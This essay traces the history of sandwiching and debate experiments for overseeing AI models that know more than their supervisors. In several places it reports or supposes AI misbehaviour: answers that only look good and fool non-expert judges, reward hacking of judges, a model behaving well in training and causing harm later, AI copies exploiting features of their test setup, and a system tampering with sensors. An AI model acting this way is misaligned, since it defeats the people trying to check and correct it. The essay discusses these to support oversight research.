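Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since it sells large models and describes the need for such research as a major reason it exists. It acknowledged that the research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. A similar worry made Cotra somewhat less enthusiastic about her own proposal. She thought an impressive demonstration was more likely than a written argument to attract investment in larger models.

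### Objections to practising on existing models

Cotra showed a draft to several researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. Yudkowsky was more supportive than she had expected, but he thought the central problem was different. GPT-3 had clearly absorbed a lot of medical knowledge, yet nobody knew where in the network it was or how to make the model apply it. Human feedback only acts on the model from outside, so he had more hope for methods that would find the knowledge inside the model and use it.

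Cotra replied that she was also excited about such work, but doubted that existing tools for looking inside a network would help once a model used concepts people do not understand. She revised the draft to put less emphasis on human feedback.

Yudkowsky also questioned whether success with existing models would carry over to much stronger ones. Suppose non-experts use some method to get answers from a model, and experts confirm that the answers are good. The method may have worked only because the model could not yet predict human psychology in detail, or because training had only weakly optimized its answers for human approval. It may also have worked because the model had not changed the world around it, so test conditions still resembled training conditions. A far more capable system could break all of these conditions. He wanted researchers to list the conditions in an experiment that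 its success might depend on.

Later experiments support his concern about the effort that goes into winning approval. In Wang's study of mathematics problems, a judge that was fairly useful before training came to accept most wrong answers, because training kept rewarding whatever it approved. The kind of judge and the kind of problems stayed the same, and only the effort to win the judge's approval increased.

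Cotra anticipated another objection, that a model might behave well because it knows it is in training and then cause harm once it is free to act. She admitted that her projects did not directly address this possibility, but pointed out that most other research did not either. She expected milder forms of the behaviour to appear first, so that researchers working with real models could notice and study them.

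Hubinger made the more practical objection that a good medical adviser would need a lot of specialised engineering that taught researchers nothing about alignment. He would rather have asked them to make GPT-3 answer questions truthfully. Cotra replied that researchers could skip that engineering, since usefulness was only a sign that they had chosen a hard enough problem. She also feared that a call for honesty would lead people to correct mistakes that anyone could spot, instead of studying models that knew more than their supervisors. Hubinger found this point persuasive but still expected a lot of wasted product work. Few researchers ended up trying to build products. The experiments mostly used exam questions, short stories and programming problems, which are closer to what he wanted.

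### Answers that only look good

After Cotra published the proposal, a commenter predicted that it would fail if people's feedback was also the measure of success. The model could learn to give answers that merely looked good, and the people would then report that the method had worked.

Cotra agreed that this was a major problem. Sandwiching deals with it by having experts check the result, and she agreed with the commenter that neither the experts nor any data from them should be used in training. She said she should have emphasised this more. But she did not expect ordinary human feedback to produce the most impressive results, because getting expert-level work from non-expert supervision would look more impressive.

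Her answer addresses how the results are measured, but not how the model is trained. Expert reviewers can discover that the non-experts rewarded mistakes that looked good, and the researchers can then try another method. But the non-experts still have no way to avoid rewarding such mistakes, and the reviewers can catch them only if the model can't fool the reviewers too.

The commenter also doubted that the problem was new, since people have faced it for centuries without finding a good solution. In the commenter's example, a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract knows what it should achieve but cannot check the legal work, while the lawyer knows the law but not exactly what the owner wants. The expert who reviews the result corresponds to a business owner with legal training, who would usually end up with a better contract.

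If the comparison holds, researchers could have studied parts of sandwiching before any suitable model existed by having a human expert play the model. They would have learned how people explain what they want to someone who knows more. But a lawyer is a poor substitute for a model in other ways, because a client cannot make a lawyer forget a conversation and start again, as Bowman and colleagues' participants could with their model, or retrain a lawyer on thousands of corrected contracts.

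### Debate with much weaker programs

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) tested part of debate in natural language, using programs that could not write an argument or reply to an opponent. The questions came from English reading-comprehension exams for Chinese students. Each program received an answer to defend and picked sentences from the passage to convince a judge of that answer. Some programs only compared words. Others used BERT, a 2018 language model hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3.

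In one test, the programs competed by adding sentences to a shared pool, which contained about a fifth of the passage. People then read only the pool and answered the question. The table shows their accuracy on 100 questions from each of two collections, RACE and DREAM.

| What people read | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Sentences most similar to the question | 69.7% | 79.1% |
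| Sentences picked by a person | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| Sentences from competing programs (best of eight) | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| The whole passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |

The best programs chose useful sentences about as well as a person did, but this is only weak evidence that competition helps. A program that looked for sentences similar to the question, with no answer to defend, came within five points of the best programs on both collections. Scores for the eight competing programs also varied widely, from 66 to 73 per cent on RACE and from 70 to 84 per cent on DREAM, so picking the best one makes competition look more effective. On RACE, two programs that only compared words shared the top score.

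Even so, the experiment's result resembled one that Khan and colleagues reported five years later. In their debates about stories the judges could not read, model judges did best when they saw only the quotations. Much of what a judge gains from such debates can therefore come from programs that cannot argue.

Perez and colleagues also saw what may have been an early case of judge hacking. One program tested every sentence on the BERT judge and chose the most effective. Another had learned to predict BERT's reactions and chose sentences without consulting it. When people read a single chosen sentence from RACE, they picked the answer it supported 38 per cent of the time with the first program and 42 per cent with the second. The researchers suggest that the exhaustive search sometimes found sentences that swayed BERT for reasons irrelevant to people. The difference is small, but researchers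 could probably have begun studying this problem with the models they had in 2019.

### Which abilities had no good substitute?

Models became able to meet the different requirements of debate and sandwiching at different times. For each requirement, the table lists what researchers used instead of a capable model, when a model first met the requirement in a published study, and what researchers could not learn from the substitute.

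| Requirement | Earlier substitute | First met by a model | What the substitute could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing in language | Human debaters, informally from 2018 | Michael and colleagues (2023), though GPT-4 argued poorly; Khan and colleagues (2024) found a clear benefit | Whether honesty still wins when a debater can lie as easily as it tells the truth |
| Knowing something the judge does not | Hidden pictures and texts, from 2018 | Without hidden material: Bowman and colleagues (2022) for sandwiching, Kenton and colleagues (2024) for debate | Whether a judge can follow better reasoning, and not only use better evidence |
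| Outperforming non-experts | A human expert as adviser, which is only a partial substitute | Bowman and colleagues (2022), narrowly | Whether people can draw out knowledge that a model has but does not reliably use |
| Learning from the game | Tree search in the digit game; practice and bonuses for people | Perez and colleagues (2019) for choosing sentences; Radhakrishnan (2023) for written arguments | Whether long training teaches better arguments or ways to fool the judge |

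Sandwiching depended most on better models. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, even with the best prompting method, the model scored only about eight points higher on the exam questions than the average participant working alone. A much weaker model would have been little help to these participants. To run the experiment earlier, the researchers would have had to recruit people who knew less or give them less time.

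Human debaters were a better substitute, but preparing them took a lot of work. Irving and Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that the important question is whether honesty is the winning strategy, not whether an average honest debater beats an average liar. Experimenters therefore have to train the debaters before they measure the judge, and may have to find or train new ones whenever they change the task. People can practise for weeks, but a model can play thousands of debates and learn from each result.

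These experiments need capable models, but not necessarily large ones. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to debate. It was much smaller than the 52-billion-parameter assistant that Bowman and colleagues used in 2022, but it was newer and could write a two-round debate. Small models are no longer useless for studying debate, though Anthropic may have been right that they were in 2023.

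Results from small models may still not carry over to large ones. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways of training a strong model on a weak model's labels. The weak model, which stood in for human supervisors, had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. Two researchers had recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap in seven days. After five more days and 800 combined hours of work, the copies of Claude recovered 97 per cent.

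Their best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on new mathematics tasks and 47 per cent on coding. But when Anthropic used it to train Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, it produced no statistically significant improvement. The company warns against reading too much into this result, because it tried only one method and scored it in a simple way. It also found that the copies of Claude tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given. The study supports using small models to search for promising methods, as well as Anthropic's earlier argument that researchers have to retest those methods on larger models.

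### Other causes of delay

GPT-3 appeared in 2020, two years before the first sandwiching experiment and three years before Michael and colleagues published debates with GPT-4. Cotra attributed only part of this delay to the models. When she wrote her proposal, she thought people could already be doing such work but weren't, and she guessed it would take a couple more years without a deliberate push. Only a few organisations offered jobs in the area, which she called a big bottleneck.

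Cotra gave an example of how much depended on individuals. In 2020, Paul Christiano led a project at OpenAI that used human feedback to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. She considered this the closest thing to what she had in mind. Without him, she thought, a study of similar size and quality would probably have taken another year or so.

Access to models was also limited. Cotra noted that AI companies were almost the only places where researchers could do this work. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company gave some outside researchers access that year, before Claude was on sale, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. Training a model as a debater required more than this kind of access. Capable open models later removed much of that obstacle, as Arnesen and colleagues'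 work at New York University shows.

Suitable questions also took time to produce. QuALITY appeared only in 2021. It supplied questions for the main debate studies in which the judge couldn't see the story, and for part of the first sandwiching experiment. But a lack of data can't explain the whole delay, because Perez and colleagues had used existing exams in 2019.

Finding judges probably delayed the research less than anything else did. Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very advanced system might require thousands or tens of thousands of people, but Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues each used 30 or fewer in their main experiments.

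The timing suggests that models' limited ability to argue was an obstacle for debate experiments. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had the questions and paid judges they needed, and GPT-3 had existed for two years, but they still hired people to write the arguments. Radhakrishnan found that earlier models at Anthropic lost coherence over several rounds of debate. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Michael and colleagues published debates with it before the end of the year. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported a benefit from debates between models.

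Human and organisational factors delayed sandwiching more than a lack of strong models did. The idea dates only from 2021, and the first test needed just ten participants, existing questions and a chat assistant.

### Are suitable tasks running out?

Sandwiching needs a model that is better than the non-experts but not better than the experts. Yudkowsky liked the idea partly because it lets researchers safely test whether a model misleads people. They can see whether their method stops the model from fooling people who are easy to fool, and then check the result with people who are harder to fool. The check works only while the model is too weak to fool the second group, and Yudkowsky warned against trying this too many times or with too capable a system.

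Cotra knew this opportunity would not last. Once a model is better than every expert at a task without a clear score, no expert can provide a reliable standard for it. She hoped researchers could do most of the work before then. She later said she was still fairly optimistic about using sandwiching to test methods such as carefully designed forms of debate.

On some tasks, models caught up quickly. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues' model was far below the experts on QuALITY. Two years later, Khan and colleagues' model judge came close to the expert score when it could read the story, although it chose between two answers instead of four. In the same year, CriticGPT found more planted bugs than experienced contractors did, so those contractors could not have served as the experts in a sandwiching experiment on the same task.

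Elasky and colleagues ran into this shortage when they chose problems for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They needed tasks that a program could score and that still challenged the best models. Most of the benchmarks they surveyed either were *saturated*, meaning leading models already scored close to the maximum, or had too many wrong labels. They settled on ARC-AGI-2 and CodeContests+, a version of an older set of programming problems with extra tests, written by language models, to judge solutions more accurately. Even on these tasks, the stronger models solved between 60 and 74 per cent of the problems on their own.

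A model can score high on a benchmark without being better than experts at their jobs. Elasky and colleagues note that progress has been slower in areas such as creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, where no program can check the result. Experts may stay ahead of models for longer in these areas, but they also disagree more about what a good answer is. Tasks on which people still beat models are therefore not necessarily running out, but it is harder to find ones that also have answers everyone trusts.

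Researchers can partly avoid the problem by establishing correct answers without relying on an expert's ability. They can plant known errors in a program, run hidden tests, or use mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They can also use a weaker model as the judge, since any new model will be stronger than many older ones. With these methods, researchers can continue debate experiments long after models have overtaken human experts.

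These substitutes leave out much of what sandwiching was meant to study. A weak model does not make the same mistakes as a person, and developers could train a model directly on a task that a program can score, without debate or human supervision. Cotra also saw a limit to judging advice by waiting to see how it turns out, because a sufficiently capable system could tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to observe the outcome.
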